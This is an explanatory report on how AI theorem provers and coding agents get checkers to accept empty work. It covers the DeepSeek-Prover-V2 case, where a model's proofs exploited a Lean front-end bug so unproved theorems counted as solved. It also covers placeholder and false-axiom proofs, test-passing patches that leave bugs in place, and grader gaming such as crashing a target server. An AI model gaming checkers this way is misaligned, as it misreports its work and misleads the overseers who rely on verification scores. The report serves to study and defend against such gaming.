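# How AI provers and coding agents pass checkers without doing the work, and what this means for cryptographic proofs of compliance

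## What a checker certifies and what counts as gaming it

A checker is a program that accepts or rejects a piece of work. A proof checker accepts a mathematical proof if every step follows from the rules of logic. A test suite runs software on chosen inputs and accepts it if the outputs match the expected ones. AI developers rely on both because a checker can grade millions of answers without a human reading them. Developers train theorem provers (AI systems that write formal proofs) and coding agents (AI systems that edit and run software) on checkers' verdicts, and they rank the finished systems by how much of their work a checker accepts.

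Some of that accepted work is empty, such as a proof that assumes its own conclusion or a repair that passes the tests but leaves the bug in place. Researchers use the term reward hacking for earning a high score on a flawed measure of success without achieving the intended goal. The same problem could affect a newer kind of checker, which verifies compliance proofs. These are cryptographic proofs that an AI system, or the way its developer trained or ran it, satisfies a stated rule. A good cryptographic checker accepts false claims only with negligible probability, but that guarantee covers the claim as written, which may differ slightly from what a regulator cares about. This kind of gap is easiest to see in mathematical proof, because proof checkers are about the strictest checkers in common use.

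### A Lean proof, from statement to score

A proof assistant is software for writing proofs in a formal language and checking them automatically. Most AI provers write proofs for one called Lean. Lean's developers report that more than 750 contributors have formalized over 270,000 theorems in it.

To prove in Lean that the sum of two even numbers is even, someone first writes the theorem in Lean's language. This formal statement amounts to "for all natural numbers m and n, if m is even and n is even, then m + n is even". The word "even" refers to a library definition, under which a number is even if it equals r + r for some r. The meaning of the formal statement depends on such definitions. If the library defined "even" wrongly, Lean would check proofs about the wrong notion without detecting the mistake.

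Authors rarely write out every logical step of a proof. Instead they use tactics, which are commands that build the proof piece by piece. Lean keeps a list of goals, each containing a statement still to be proved and the facts available for proving it. Here the first tactic introduces m, n and the two assumptions. The second unpacks the assumptions, so that m = a + a and n = b + b. The third supplies a + b as the number whose double is m + n, which leaves the goal (a + a) + (b + b) = (a + b) + (a + b). An arithmetic tactic proves that goal, and the proof is complete because no goals remain.

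The tactics build a proof term, a fully explicit record of the argument. Lean treats a proposition as a type (a kind of data) and a proof as an item of that type, so the kernel checks a proof by checking that the item has the right type. According to the Lean Language Reference's *Tactic Proofs*, a bug in a tactic should at worst produce a confusing error message, because the kernel checks the resulting term anyway. The kernel can stay small because other parts of Lean have already translated the author's convenient notation into a much simpler core language, as the Lean Language Reference's *Elaboration and Compilation* describes. Programmers have also independently rewritten the kernel in other languages, so people can compare their results. Rocq Prover's *Core language* describes the same arrangement in the Rocq proof assistant, where tactics build a term and a kernel verifies it.

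A proof can satisfy the kernel and still lack an argument. People drafting a proof in Lean often write the placeholder "sorry" where a piece is missing, and Lean fills the gap with an axiom, a statement it accepts without proof. This axiom can prove anything, so no finished proof should depend on it.

Other axioms are respectable. Mathematicians working in Lean routinely use three standard ones:

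- `propext`: two propositions that imply each other are equal.
- `Quot.sound`: if a relation links two elements, they become equal once one groups elements by that relation.
- `Classical.choice`: from the bare fact that a type has a member, one may take a member.

Anyone can declare more axioms. Lean cannot check whether a new axiom is consistent with the rest, according to Lean's *Axioms*, and with a false one a user can prove that 2 = 5. The kernel correctly accepts that proof, since 2 = 5 does follow from the axiom. To help users catch such axioms, Lean tracks which ones a theorem depends on, including those it inherits from other theorems, but it prints the list only on request. The blue check marks that Lean's editor shows beside a proved theorem appear even when a lemma the proof depends on contains a placeholder, according to the Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof*.

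The harness is the software that runs the checker, reads its result and records the score. Adamczewski and Bloom (2026), in *FrontierMath Erdős*, describe an unusually careful harness. Their benchmark asks AI systems to prove or disprove 68 conjectures that were open in August 2026. The best system, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, settled two of them within the budget of $300 per problem. The AI system works in an isolated environment without network access, and only the source text of its proof leaves that environment. A second environment holds a clean copy of Lean and Comparator, a tool from the nonprofit that develops Lean. Comparator compiles the submission inside a sandbox, because compiling a Lean file can execute arbitrary code. It then compares the theorem and every definition it depends on with a trusted copy, rejects any axiom beyond the standard three, and runs the whole proof through the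 kernel from scratch. The verdict is produced outside the sandbox, where the submission's code cannot alter it.

An ordinary successful compile establishes far less. It lets through placeholders, unsound axioms and theorems that the prover has restated to its own advantage, all of which Xin, Schneidman and colleagues (2026), in *AXLE*, call common in AI-generated proofs. Even replaying a file through the kernel does not show that it proves the requested theorem, because the file could contain only other sound theorems. *OEIS Open* (2026), a benchmark built on conjectures about integer sequences, distinguishes a tool that certifies only that everything in a file is sound from a stricter tool that also certifies that the file proves the target theorem.

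### What a passing test shows

Programmers mostly check code with tests instead of proofs. A test runs the program on a particular input and compares the output with an expected value, and a test suite is a collection of tests. SWE-bench, a widely used family of benchmarks for coding agents, works this way. The agent gets a description of a real bug in an open-source project and writes a patch, which counts if it passes a test suite. Benchmark designers usually hide some of the tests from the agent while it works.

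Suppose a test suite runs a sorting function on twenty lists. A pass shows that the function sorted those twenty. A proof that it sorts every list also covers the lists nobody thought to test, but the proof, like the tests, depends on a correct definition of "sorted".

The usual way to qualify tests does little to close this gap. Designers check that the tests fail on the buggy program and pass once the official fix is applied. *SWEPatchTest* (2026) points out that this shows the tests recognize one correct patch, but not whether they accept other correct patches or reject incorrect ones.

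*SWE-ABS* (2026) measured the second problem by running stronger tests on 11,041 patches that had passed the tests of SWE-benchVerified. The patches came from the top 30 agents on the leaderboard. The stronger tests rejected 2,184 patches, or 19.78%. In one task, the original test tried only text strings as passwords, so 25 patches passed without a conversion step that other kinds of input need. An earlier study of three systems, which *What's in a Benchmark?* (2026) summarizes, found that on average 7.8% of passing patches were wrong.

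The higher figure may be too high, because tests can also be too strict. *Spec-Test Coverage Gap* (2026) flagged 117 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified because their tests require things that the task description doesn't specify, so part of the rejected fifth could be sound work. Still, both estimates put the share of wrong patches among accepted ones well above zero. A proof that has passed a harness like Comparator's carries no comparable risk of being wrong, as long as the statement is right.

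### Training on the verdict

The simplest way to train a prover on a checker is to give a reward of 1 for an accepted proof and 0 for anything else. The prover, a language model, writes several candidate proofs of a formal statement, and the checker grades each one. A common method then gives each candidate a weight, which is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. If the checker accepts two candidates out of eight, the average is 0.25, each accepted proof gets a weight of about +1.7 and each rejected one about −0.6. The reason a proof was accepted does not affect its weight. Training then makes the accepted proofs more probable and the rejected ones less so. If all eight receive the same reward, the model learns nothing from that statement. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (Tan, 2026) describes this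 scheme for programs in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier, though its first training run also gave 0.1 for a program that compiled but did not verify.

Training also favours fast checkers, because a single training step may require checking thousands of proofs. Xin and colleagues built their checker for this workload, and at the median it ran about ten times faster than SafeVerify, the stricter tool in *OEIS Open*, and 99 times faster than Comparator. It is faster partly because it skips the replay through the kernel, which leaves it with no defence against certain rare attacks. Xin and colleagues acknowledge this and judge the attacks unlikely in typical AI-generated proofs. That may well be right for current provers, but training changes a prover in response to its checker, so the attacks may become more common.

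### Where acceptance and success come apart

A checker's verdict can fail to match real success because of a problem in the statement, the assumptions, the checker's own code, or the harness around it.

The statement may differ from what its author meant. Lean can check that a proof establishes a statement, but not that the statement is the intended one, and the Lean Language Reference tells users to keep the two questions separate. In one of Tan's held-out test tasks, about packing cowbells, the formal specification required only that the answer be at least zero. The trained model wrote a program that always returns 0, and the verifier correctly accepted it. For a coding agent, the tests serve as the statement, and they may cover only part of the bug report they stand in for.

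The assumptions are whatever the work relies on but does not establish. In Lean these are the axioms, including the one that lets a placeholder stand in for a missing proof. Code has a looser equivalent, since tests often replace a database or network connection with a stand-in that always responds correctly. Anyone who trusts the pass assumes that the real one behaves the same way.

The checker's own code can contain bugs. A bug in a kernel could let through a proof of something false, even if the theorem is stated as intended and the proof uses no suspicious axiom. Running several independently written kernels helps, because a false proof then has to get past all of them. A test suite could have a similar bug, such as a comparison routine that treats a failed calculation as equal to any expected value.

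The harness can make a correct verdict misleading. It may send the wrong file to the checker, leave the tests where the agent can edit them, or count the absence of an error message as success.

Practitioners had independently arrived at a similar list. After a prover from the Chinese company DeepSeek exposed a bug in Lean, Rute (2025), in *What are all the checks in Mathlib*, asked other Lean users which safeguards their main library had. He wanted to know whether anything checked that the kernel accepts each proof, that no extra axioms are used, that the recorded statement is the expected one, and that Lean recorded the theorem at all. The last check is easy to overlook because a theorem that is never recorded produces no failed check.

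The places overlap slightly. If a submission redefines a word that the theorem uses, the failure could be classed as a changed statement or as the harness failing to compare the statement with a trusted copy. Sorting failures by place is useful mainly because the remedies differ. A human expert who rereads the statement may catch an error in it that a second kernel would miss, but will not find a kernel bug.

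### What counts as gaming

An AI system games a checker when the checker accepts its work through a loophole and optimization pressure favoured that result. A loophole lets work pass without doing what the checker's owner meant the checker to certify. Optimization pressure is the tendency of training on a score, or selecting by it, to favour whatever raises the score. Selection can happen long after training, as when a user samples a thousand candidate proofs and keeps the one that passes.

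Some invented cases show where this draws the line.

A developer trains a prover on ten thousand formal statements. Whoever wrote one of them mistyped a condition, so that no number can meet it. The prover derives a contradiction from the condition, and from a contradiction anything follows. The proof is valid, with no placeholder, no odd axiom and no bug in the kernel. By the definition this is gaming. The owner wanted a proof of a real theorem and does not have one, and the reward has just made the prover a little more inclined to look for impossible conditions. One can object that the prover did precisely what the formal statement asked, and as a point about blame that seems right: the fault lies with the person who mistyped. The definition concerns what the score is worth, though, and here it is worth nothing. (Had the typing error produced a stronger theorem, one that implies the intended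 theorem, there would be no loophole, because the owner would have what they wanted.)

A student leaves a placeholder in a lemma and forgets about it. The department's grading script looks only for error messages, so it marks the exercise complete. The script has a loophole, but the student made an honest mistake, because nothing had selected the file for its ability to pass. If a prover in training produces the identical file and gets a reward for it, that is gaming, because training makes the prover's slip more frequent, while the student's remains a single slip.

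Suppose a coding agent saw a project's official fix in its training data and reproduces it line for line. The patch passes the hidden tests and fixes the bug. The agent has not gamed the tests, because the patch does what they certify. But the score is weaker evidence of the agent's skill, a problem that evaluators call contamination. *What's in a Benchmark?* describes a study in which models such as OpenAI's o3-mini did worse on bugs from outside SWE-bench, and Adamczewski and Bloom chose open problems partly so that no model could have memorized a solution. Now suppose the agent remembers only the expected outputs, and writes a patch that returns them for the tested inputs and fails on all others. That patch leaves the bug in place, and it is gaming if training or selection by test results favoured it.

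A deliberate bug hunt does not count as gaming a checker, because the definition requires optimization pressure that rewards acceptance as a stand-in for the real work. For example, a Lean developer might have a model search for a proof of a false statement and reward it for any proof the kernel accepts. If the model finds one, the case has a loophole and plenty of optimization, but the developer was looking for the loophole, and nobody will count the false statement as a theorem.

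Real cases are harder to classify, mostly because trained systems also make honest mistakes. The 25 patches that left out a conversion step look more like incomplete work than like anything training had favoured, but the patches alone are not enough to tell. A loophole that an AI system uses more often as training goes on would be better evidence of gaming, but the obvious ways to count such uses miss some cases. Tan defines a hack rate as the share of accepted programs that altered the specification or used a forbidden construct to switch the verification off. The program that always returns 0 did neither, so it counts as a clean success by that measure.

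In *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, written for the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, Hamin and Edelman define cheating more broadly, as any exploitation of a gap between what a task should measure and how its designers built it. This includes contamination and what they call grader gaming, which is close to gaming as defined here. In their logs for SWE-bench Verified, at least 0.2% of runs succeeded through grader gaming and at least 0.1% through contamination. On an internal benchmark of software vulnerabilities, where some models crashed the target server instead of exploiting the intended flaw, the figure for grader gaming was at least 4.8%.

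None of these definitions requires intent. A background page from NIST, the US standards agency that houses the center, says that the validity of a measurement depends on whether a solution violates the evaluator's intent, whatever the model intended. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), likewise says that the label "cheating" does not necessarily imply an intent to deceive. Lean's manual goes further as a precaution and classes all unreviewed AI-generated proofs as "malicious". Whether models know that they are cheating is a separate question, with its own evidence. The answer does not affect the training step, which gives two accepted proofs in the same group the same positive weight even if one contains an argument and the other exploits a loophole.

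## The learned prover whose proofs never reached the kernel

The Lean bug behind Rute's questions came to light through DeepSeek-Prover-V2, released at the end of April 2025. The prover comes in two sizes, with 671 billion and 7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a neural network). Ren, Shao and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-Prover-V2*, tested both on two standard collections of competition problems written in Lean. miniF2F has 488 problems, mostly at high-school level, half for validation and half for testing. PutnamBench then had 658 problems from the Putnam, a hard mathematics competition for undergraduates in the United States and Canada.

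The large model solved 49 PutnamBench problems, with up to 1,024 attempts at each. The two earlier provers in the same table had solved seven and eight. The small model solved 13 problems that the large one had not, which brought the total to 62. Ren and colleagues presented these 13 under the heading "Skill Discovery by Reinforcement Learning". They noticed that the small model's proofs often used cardinal numbers, which measure the sizes of sets, including infinite ones, and that the large model's proofs did not. They suggested that this technique let the small model solve some of the extra problems, and they printed two of its proofs in an appendix.

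In hindsight, the results already looked odd. When both models produced proofs directly, the small one scored 23 on PutnamBench and the large one 16. Ren and colleagues called the small model's lead unexpected and took it for a mathematical skill. When the models wrote out their reasoning first, the large model's score rose to 49, but the small model's fell to 11.

### What the training rewarded

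DeepSeek built its training data by splitting hard theorems into steps. A general-purpose language model, DeepSeek-V3, sketched each proof as a series of intermediate claims with placeholders for their proofs, and a separate 7-billion-parameter prover tried to fill in the placeholders one at a time. DeepSeek also ran many rounds in which the current prover attempted problems it had not yet solved, and added the proofs Lean accepted to the training data for the next round.

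Reinforcement learning came last, with the 1-or-0 reward and the group weighting described earlier. Each iteration used 256 problems with 32 candidate proofs per problem, or 8,192 verdicts. Ren and colleagues kept only problems that were hard for the model but solvable, so that some candidates would pass and others fail. If only one of the 32 proofs is accepted, it gets a weight of about +5.6, and each of the other 31 gets about −0.2. A false acceptance therefore gets the most weight on problems where the model produces almost no real proofs. The small model learned from proofs the large one had written during this stage and from the earlier rounds, and then went through the same reinforcement learning.

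Nobody at DeepSeek read those verdicts one by one, so their reliability depended on how the harness produced them. Huajian Xin, who had worked on the previous version of the prover and the early stages of this one, told Lean users that the previous version's harness relied on Lean's warning messages. He expected the new version to do the same. Under that mechanism, a proof counted if Lean printed neither an error nor a warning about a placeholder.

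### How Lean users found the gap

Jiang (2025) posted about the PutnamBench record on 30 April in *DeepSeek-Prover V2*, a thread on the Lean community's chat forum. The first reactions were mostly admiring. George Tsoukalas, who maintains the PutnamBench leaderboard, wrote to DeepSeek to ask for the proofs.

The next morning a user named Wang Jingting, who had been running the small model locally, raised a problem with the appendix. Both printed proofs used the `apply?` tactic and otherwise seemed to prove nothing of substance. Rute agreed that the first proof looked wrong, because it ignored most of the theorem's assumptions.

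That theorem concerns an n-by-n grid of 1s and −1s in which any two rows are orthogonal (multiplying them entry by entry and adding the results gives zero). It says that if a block of a rows and b columns contains only 1s, then ab is at most n. The visible steps of the proof establish only that a and b are each at most n, which still allows a = b = n and therefore ab = n². The orthogonality of the rows rules this out, but the proof never uses it.

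Other users in Jiang's thread soon reported that both appendix proofs were incomplete. One ran the first through the Kimina Lean Server, a proof-checking service built for training provers, which classed it as valid only if placeholders were allowed. Auguste Poiroux checked all of DeepSeek's published miniF2F proofs in Lean 4.9.0, the version DeepSeek had used, and found nothing wrong. Five minutes later, Pietro Monticone pointed to a proof in the validation half that also relied on `apply?`. Poiroux's check had missed it because that check also looked for a warning that Lean had not printed.

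The users took another day to work out why. The `apply?` tactic searches Lean's library for a result that would prove the current goal. When the search failed, the tactic filled the goal with a placeholder and relied on Lean to print a warning. In Lean 4.9.0, a certain kind of type error in the same proof could make the front end (the part of Lean that turns an author's text into a proof term) abandon the theorem without reporting anything. Lean then did not print the placeholder warning, record the theorem or send it to the kernel.

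The small model's use of cardinal numbers caused this kind of type error. At least in the proofs that users could examine, the "skill" that Ren and colleagues had noticed was a way to keep Lean from reporting errors.

Eric Wieser, an experienced Lean user, explained that the tactic fills a goal it cannot prove with a placeholder to spare people an annoying error message about a goal they are still working on. When another user proposed changing this, the mathematician Patrick Massot objected to making Lean less pleasant for humans for the sake of AI agents. The behaviour makes sense for a person at an editor, who can see that the tactic has only offered suggestions, but a harness that checks only for warnings does not detect this.

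### Three proofs, and the checks that would have caught them

Users identified three affected proofs. One was for a miniF2F inequality about numbers whose product is 1, and the other two were the PutnamBench proofs in the appendix. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, 2026) later listed the same three. The evidence is a little weaker for the second PutnamBench proof. It appeared to rely on the same bug, but Thomas Zhu, who did much of the investigation, could not run the printed version because its indentation was faulty.

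Rute (2025), in *DeepSeek-Prover V2 TODO List*, went through the usual safeguards for DeepSeek's benefit and noted which would have caught the error. Other users ran several of them on the miniF2F proof. Together their results look like this:

| Check | Result for the faulty proofs |
|---|---|
| Compile in Lean 4.9.0 and read the warnings | Missed: no error and no placeholder warning |
| Open the file in the editor with Lean 4.9.0 | Missed: no placeholder warning |
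| Replay the recorded theorems through the kernel (lean4checker) | Missed if used alone: the theorem was not there to replay |
| List the theorem's axioms in Lean 4.9.0 | Caught: Lean reported that no such theorem existed |
| Look up the requested theorem in the compiled file (SafeVerify or Rob Lewis's autograder) | Caught: theorem missing |
| Compile in Lean 4.18.0 | Caught: the placeholder warning appeared |

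Rute calls replay through the kernel (third row) the gold standard in general, but here, surprisingly, it would have reported no problem, because it checks only the theorems that Lean has recorded. Listing the axioms exposed the problem by accident. It is meant to reveal the placeholder's axiom, but here it failed to find the theorem. A script that searched the output only for the placeholder's name would have accepted the proof.

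While investigating the first bug, Zhu ran into a second one in Lean 4.19.0. A related type error made the compiler print an error, as it should, but the command that lists axioms then reported that the broken theorem depended on none. With the first bug, in an older version of Lean, the compiler had printed no error and the axiom list had exposed the problem. Zhu's immediate advice was to use both checks, though he worried that a future prover might get past both.

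Ammanamanchi and colleagues write that Comparator, the strict tool that *FrontierMath Erdős* uses, would not deal with the `apply?` bug. They seem too pessimistic about the failure in Lean 4.9.0, because any tool that compares a submission with a trusted copy of the theorem must detect when the submission contains no such theorem. SafeVerify caught the miniF2F proof this way.

### An exploit, but not a soundness bug

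Before the facts were settled, participants in Jiang's thread argued over what to call the problem. Rute wrote that an AI agent had likely found and exploited a bug in Lean to produce the miniF2F proof, and at first he called it a "soundness bug". Massot asked him to stick to facts. He said the term has a precise meaning and concerns the kernel, which nobody had fooled. He mainly faulted DeepSeek's pipeline for never checking that the kernel had accepted the proof.

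Rute dropped the term but stood by the larger point. He estimated that 99% of Lean users never run an external check, and said a student could use the same trick to cheat on an assignment. He later apologized for being too sensationalist.

Rute was also partly wrong about the facts at that stage. He thought the model might have exploited the bug in the axiom-listing command, but that bug, which Zhu had discovered, affected a version of Lean that DeepSeek did not use. Zhu objected that DeepSeek probably never ran that command, and he thought the overlap was a coincidence. The next day Zhu tested the proofs in a fresh copy of Lean 4.9.0, saw how the cardinal numbers behaved, and took back much of what he had said. He now thought the small model had discovered and exploited a flaw, though not the one Rute had in mind.

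Massot correctly describes where trust in Lean rests. Lean never recorded the false theorems, so the kernel would reject any later proof that cited them, and no library of mathematics was at risk. A second, independently written kernel would not have helped, since the first one never received the proofs. DeepSeek needed a harness that checked whether Lean had recorded the theorem, instead of one that treated the absence of an error message as success.

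Rute's description is right about the verdict that people see, which comes from the front end and the harness as well as the kernel. Somewhere along that chain, an unproved statement was counted as a solved problem. "Exploiting" also fits the small model's behaviour better than "stumbling on" does. A proof of a bound on the product of two whole numbers has no reason to bring in the sizes of infinite sets, but the model's proof did so, and that detour suppressed the warning. Under the definition used here, the case is gaming if optimization pressure favoured the detour. So far, it is only clear that the detour was useful.

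The best evidence on that point comes from Huajian Xin, who had seen no use of `apply?` in proofs from the previous version of the prover, which ran in the same Lean environment. If the checker stayed the same and the behaviour is new, the new training is the obvious explanation. The evidence is still circumstantial, because DeepSeek has not published how often the pattern appeared as training went on, and the new version differed in many ways besides the amount of reinforcement learning.

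Rute himself raised the objection that if the trick works on any theorem, the model should have used it everywhere. One user guessed that training had not gone on long enough for the habit to spread. The trick may also be less common because it needs two elements in the same proof, and `apply?` alone usually triggers the warning. The large model is harder to explain. It went through the same kind of reinforcement learning, but none of its accepted PutnamBench proofs turned out to use the trick. Perhaps it found enough real proofs that the fake ones never gained much of an advantage, but nobody has tested this.

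Ammanamanchi and colleagues conclude that provers trained by reinforcement learning "will find and exploit any verification loophole that increases reward". A commenter on Rute's list said much the same in May 2025. Three proofs from one family of models are too little evidence for a claim about "any" loophole. Even without that claim, the commenter's advice that laboratories use the safest possible proof checking during training is sound, because repairing a prover after the computing budget is gone costs more.

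### The corrected numbers

The suspicion soon spread beyond the forum. InfoQ (2025), a technology news site, quoted Elliot Glazer, lead mathematician at the research group Epoch AI, who said that discussion among Lean users suggested the PutnamBench proofs were nonsense. He was wrong about the large model's proofs. DeepSeek sent all 49 to Tsoukalas, who reported in Jiang's thread on 3 June that they had all passed SafeVerify.

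He did lower the score, but for a different reason. Two of the 49 formal statements contained slight errors that made the problems much easier than intended. After he sent DeepSeek the corrected statements, the count stood at 47 out of 657. Later papers cite that figure, including *Goedel-Prover-V2*, which describes a competing prover, and *Pythagoras-Prover* (2026). The `apply?` bug did not cause the drop from 49 to 47. The appendix also happened to contain two faulty PutnamBench proofs, but those came from the small model and were never among the 49.

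DeepSeek revised its paper in the summer of 2025 and dropped the claim about the small model. According to users who compared the versions, DeepSeek now acknowledges that the small model used the bug to pass several PutnamBench problems, and says that the behaviour is absent from the large model's output. The users don't give an exact number, so it remains uncertain how many of the 13 extra problems the small model had really solved.

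DeepSeek also removed the faulty miniF2F proof from its published files, and one entry in the paper's table for the validation half fell from 18 out of 18 to 17 out of 18. The proof probably dates from a stage of training before the large model's final attempts, although a user attributed it to the large model because the table bears that model's name. In the first version of the paper, Ren and colleagues say that the validation results accumulated over the whole training curriculum. They credit 220 of the 244 validation problems (90.2%) to DeepSeek-V3 working with the 7-billion-parameter prover. The large model's final attempts added only two more, both in a different category from the faulty proof. If the proof does date from the earlier stage, it would have entered the training data along with every other accepted proof, and the next models would have learned from it as an example of good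 work.

Other researchers adjusted their comparisons. *Prover Agent* (2025) reports that the `apply?` bug and a separate bug in a tool for running Lean could let invalid proofs be accepted. It takes DeepSeek's figures from the revised paper and reruns the Goedel-Prover-V2 baseline to check it.

### What later audits found

The broadest audit of released proofs suggests that the affected proofs were isolated accidents rather than signs of a common problem. In *ProofGate*, Yang, Satarla and Marripalapu checked the axioms behind 635 published proofs of miniF2F problems, 438 from DeepSeek-Prover-V2 and 197 from Kimina-Prover-72B. None contained a placeholder. Under their strictest standard, all 438 DeepSeek proofs and 186 of the 197 Kimina proofs passed. The other 11 did real computations, but they used `native_decide`, a tactic that settles a claim by running compiled code, so a reader has to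 trust Lean's compiler as well as its kernel.

The audit appears to have covered files that Lean users had already cleaned. DeepSeek's original release had 439 miniF2F proofs, and 438 remained after the company withdrew the faulty one. Lean users had already found the same result in May 2025, when one of them listed the axioms of every proof in the original release and only the `apply?` proof failed. Including that proof, the failure rate is one in 636.

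Yang and colleagues could also audit only what developers had chosen to publish. For Goedel-Prover-V2, they found that the "released proofs" were only the benchmark's statements with placeholders instead of proofs. miniF2F is also the easier of the two benchmarks, and a loophole adds little to the score of a prover that can solve nearly nine problems in ten honestly.

The results differ on harder problems with the small model. Vamshi and Yang (2026), in *Reward-Oracle MCTS for Formal Theorem Proving*, ran DeepSeek's 7-billion-parameter model on 659 PutnamBench problems using plain sampling and a tree search. In plain sampling, the model wrote a fixed number of independent proofs. The tree search planned each proof in steps and made more attempts at the plans that scored well, based partly on how many of their proofs the checker accepted. Vamshi and Yang then used Lean to list the axioms behind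 every accepted proof.

| Method | Attempts per problem | Problems accepted | Resting on a placeholder | Left after the audit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sampling | 32 | 13 | 4 | 9 |
| Plain sampling | 128 | 18 | 8 | 10 |
| Tree search | 32 | 27 | 11 | 16 |
| Tree search | 128 | 44 | 19 | 25 |

Between 31% and 44% of the apparent successes were fake. The correction most affects the estimated benefit of extra attempts. With plain sampling, going from 32 to 128 attempts seemed to add five solved problems, but the audit eliminated four of them. Tree search still beats plain sampling by about the same factor after the correction, so the paper's main comparison holds. Vamshi and Yang do not blame the search for the fake proofs, and the results support this view, since the fake share at 128 attempts is nearly the same for both methods. A better search finds more of whatever the checker accepts.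 These counts come from single runs on a benchmark where the model solves few problems, so the exact percentages could easily change.

The same audit found no placeholder behind any successful proof from the other two models, Goedel-Prover-V2-8B and a 7-billion-parameter Kimina prover, on any of four benchmarks. DeepSeek's small model also had none on miniF2F or two collections of physics problems, although it sometimes attempted the trick there. Vamshi and Yang suggest that the graduate-level physics was too unfamiliar for the model to build the surrounding proof that the trick needs.

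These experiments ran on Lean 4.15.0, where the failure differed slightly from the original. Lean users had traced the silent disappearance of theorems to versions up to 4.12.0. Lean 4.15.0 did record the theorem and listed the placeholder's axiom among its dependencies, but the harness accepted it because its scan for placeholders found none. Ammanamanchi and colleagues date the fix for the `apply?` bug to Lean 4.20.0, which would explain why part of the problem remained. The harness was built on the Kimina Lean Server, which had flagged one of DeepSeek's appendix proofs in May 2025, so a tool's good reputation does not guarantee that a particular version or set-up is reliable.

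Vamshi and Yang call for "kernel-level" auditing of accepted proofs, especially when search produces an unusual jump in the number of solved problems. Their own check was simpler than that name suggests. They added one command to each accepted file and compiled it again, without replaying anything through the kernel. They acknowledge that this relies on Lean's own record of which axioms a theorem uses, which wrongly showed no problem in Zhu's example from Lean 4.19.0. The command would still have exposed the miniF2F proof in 2025, before DeepSeek published it, and it removed 19 of the 44 problems that the small model had apparently solved with tree search.

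## Proofs that assume what they should show

The command that exposed those 19 false successes lists the axioms a theorem depends on. The list matters because a proof can be valid at every step and still establish nothing if its axioms include the claim itself or a contradiction.

### How one false axiom proves everything

Suppose someone adds the axiom "every natural number is less than 100" to a Lean file and then tries to prove Goldbach's conjecture, which says that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. The axiom implies that 100 < 100, but Lean's library already contains a proof that no number is less than itself. Any statement follows from this contradiction, including Goldbach's conjecture.

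The rule follows from ordinary reasoning. By the axiom, 100 < 100 is true, so the statement "100 < 100, or Goldbach's conjecture holds" is also true. The library shows that the first half is false, so the second half must be true. The proof uses no facts about primes, and the same steps would prove that the conjecture is false.

A true axiom can also ruin a test. In their audit of Lean benchmarks, Ammanamanchi and colleagues flagged 199 added axioms, all of them in ProverBench, DeepSeek's own collection of 325 problems. One axiom they print is that if a > −1, then −a/(1 + a) > −1. This is true because −a/(1 + a) equals 1/(1 + a) − 1, and 1/(1 + a) is positive. But a problem that depends on this inequality no longer tests anything, because the benchmark's designers supplied the axiom and a prover can cite it without proving the inequality or adding an assumption of its own.

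### What an axiom report shows

An axiom report lists every axiom a theorem depends on, including those its lemmas use. It does not show whether an added axiom is true, so a reader has to find the declaration and judge it. A prover can also keep an assumption out of the report by making it a condition of the theorem. For example, "If Goldbach's conjecture holds, then Goldbach's conjecture holds" can be proved without any axioms. The condition is obvious in this example, but in other theorems it may be hidden in a custom definition that few people read.

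Placeholders in supporting lemmas are easier to catch. Lean prints its warning only at the lemma with the gap, and a search of the main proof for "sorry" finds nothing, but the axiom report does list the placeholder's axiom. The report doesn't show where the gap is, or whether it covers a routine calculation or the central argument. Benchmark files carry a related risk, because other proofs can cite an unsolved problem that ends in a placeholder. Ammanamanchi and colleagues recommend a Lean keyword, `proof_wanted`, which states a theorem without making it citable.

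Some placeholders are already in the project when the agent starts. Lwin (2026), in *FORALL-LEAN-AGENT for Auditable Reasoning in Formal Mathematics and Software Verification*, ran coding agents on 100 proof tasks from 11 software repositories. Some lemmas in these repositories rest on placeholders or on trust in the compiler, and the benchmark's rules let agents use them. Under those rules, Claude Opus 5 solved all 100 tasks, both on its own and inside Lwin's framework, which adds a separate reviewer and an axiom check. When Lwin counted only proofs that rest on the three standard axioms, the total fell to 89 for the agent on its own and 96 inside the framework. So at least seven of the eleven tasks that the unaided agent lost could be proved from the standard axioms alone. A reader who sees "100 out of 100" would probably assume more than the proofs establish.

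The 11 Kimina proofs that used the `native_decide` tactic require trust in Lean's compiler as well as its kernel, and the compiler is a far larger program. The tactic is for claims that can be settled by calculation, such as whether a particular large number is prime. The kernel can do the calculation itself, but slowly. With `native_decide`, Lean runs compiled code instead and accepts the answer through a special axiom.

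The axiom report lists this special axiom, but it cannot show that the compiled code calculated the right result. Lean lets programmers attach faster compiled code to a function, and the fast version may give different results from the definition the kernel uses. Ammanamanchi and colleagues note that such replacements, and compiler bugs, have led to proofs of false statements.

This has already come up with a prominent AI system from the company Harmonic, whose published proofs of problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad used `native_decide`. Kim Morrison, a Lean developer, reviewed the uses by hand and concluded that they were fine, though a bit scary because the compiled code had triggered runtime errors. Niels Voss included the case in a history of earlier scares, posted in reply to *Standards for Lean proofs of unsolved problems*, where Rute (2025) asked how the Lean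 community should handle claims from amateurs and AI systems.

Voss's history also includes two cases from 2023 in which Lean experts proved a falsehood without leaving a trace in the axiom report. Jannis Limperg did it with Lean's programming facilities, and Mario Carneiro found a way to use `native_decide` without its axiom appearing. The report normally comes from the same Lean process that ran the submitted code, which may have tampered with it. A harness for potentially hostile submissions therefore has to recheck the proof in a clean process, as Comparator does.

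Fewer checks can be enough when a proof's author is cooperative. Buhai (2025), in *Vibe coding safety*, describes using AI to write a Lean proof of a linear algebra result from a recent paper. Buhai confirmed that the file compiled, looked for placeholders and axioms, and printed the axiom report. Buhai then read the two custom definitions in the main theorem, a check that no axiom report can replace.

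### A solver that discovered a false axiom

The clearest numbers on assumption cheating predate the current generation of provers. Blaauwbroek, Olšák and colleagues (2024) built *Graph2Tac*, a neural network that suggests tactics for Coq, the proof assistant now called Rocq. A search program tries the suggestions until it completes a proof or runs out of time. To test the solver on unfamiliar mathematics, they kept whole packages of theorems out of the training data.

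After running the benchmark, Blaauwbroek and colleagues found that three of the test packages contained inconsistent axioms. Programmers use these during development, for example to skip a proof temporarily, but don't intend finished theorems to rely on them. In a package called tlc, one axiom asserted False, the proposition that has no proof. The main version of the solver used it to "prove" 192 of the 500 test theorems (38.4%). They called the discovery impressive and removed tlc from their main results.

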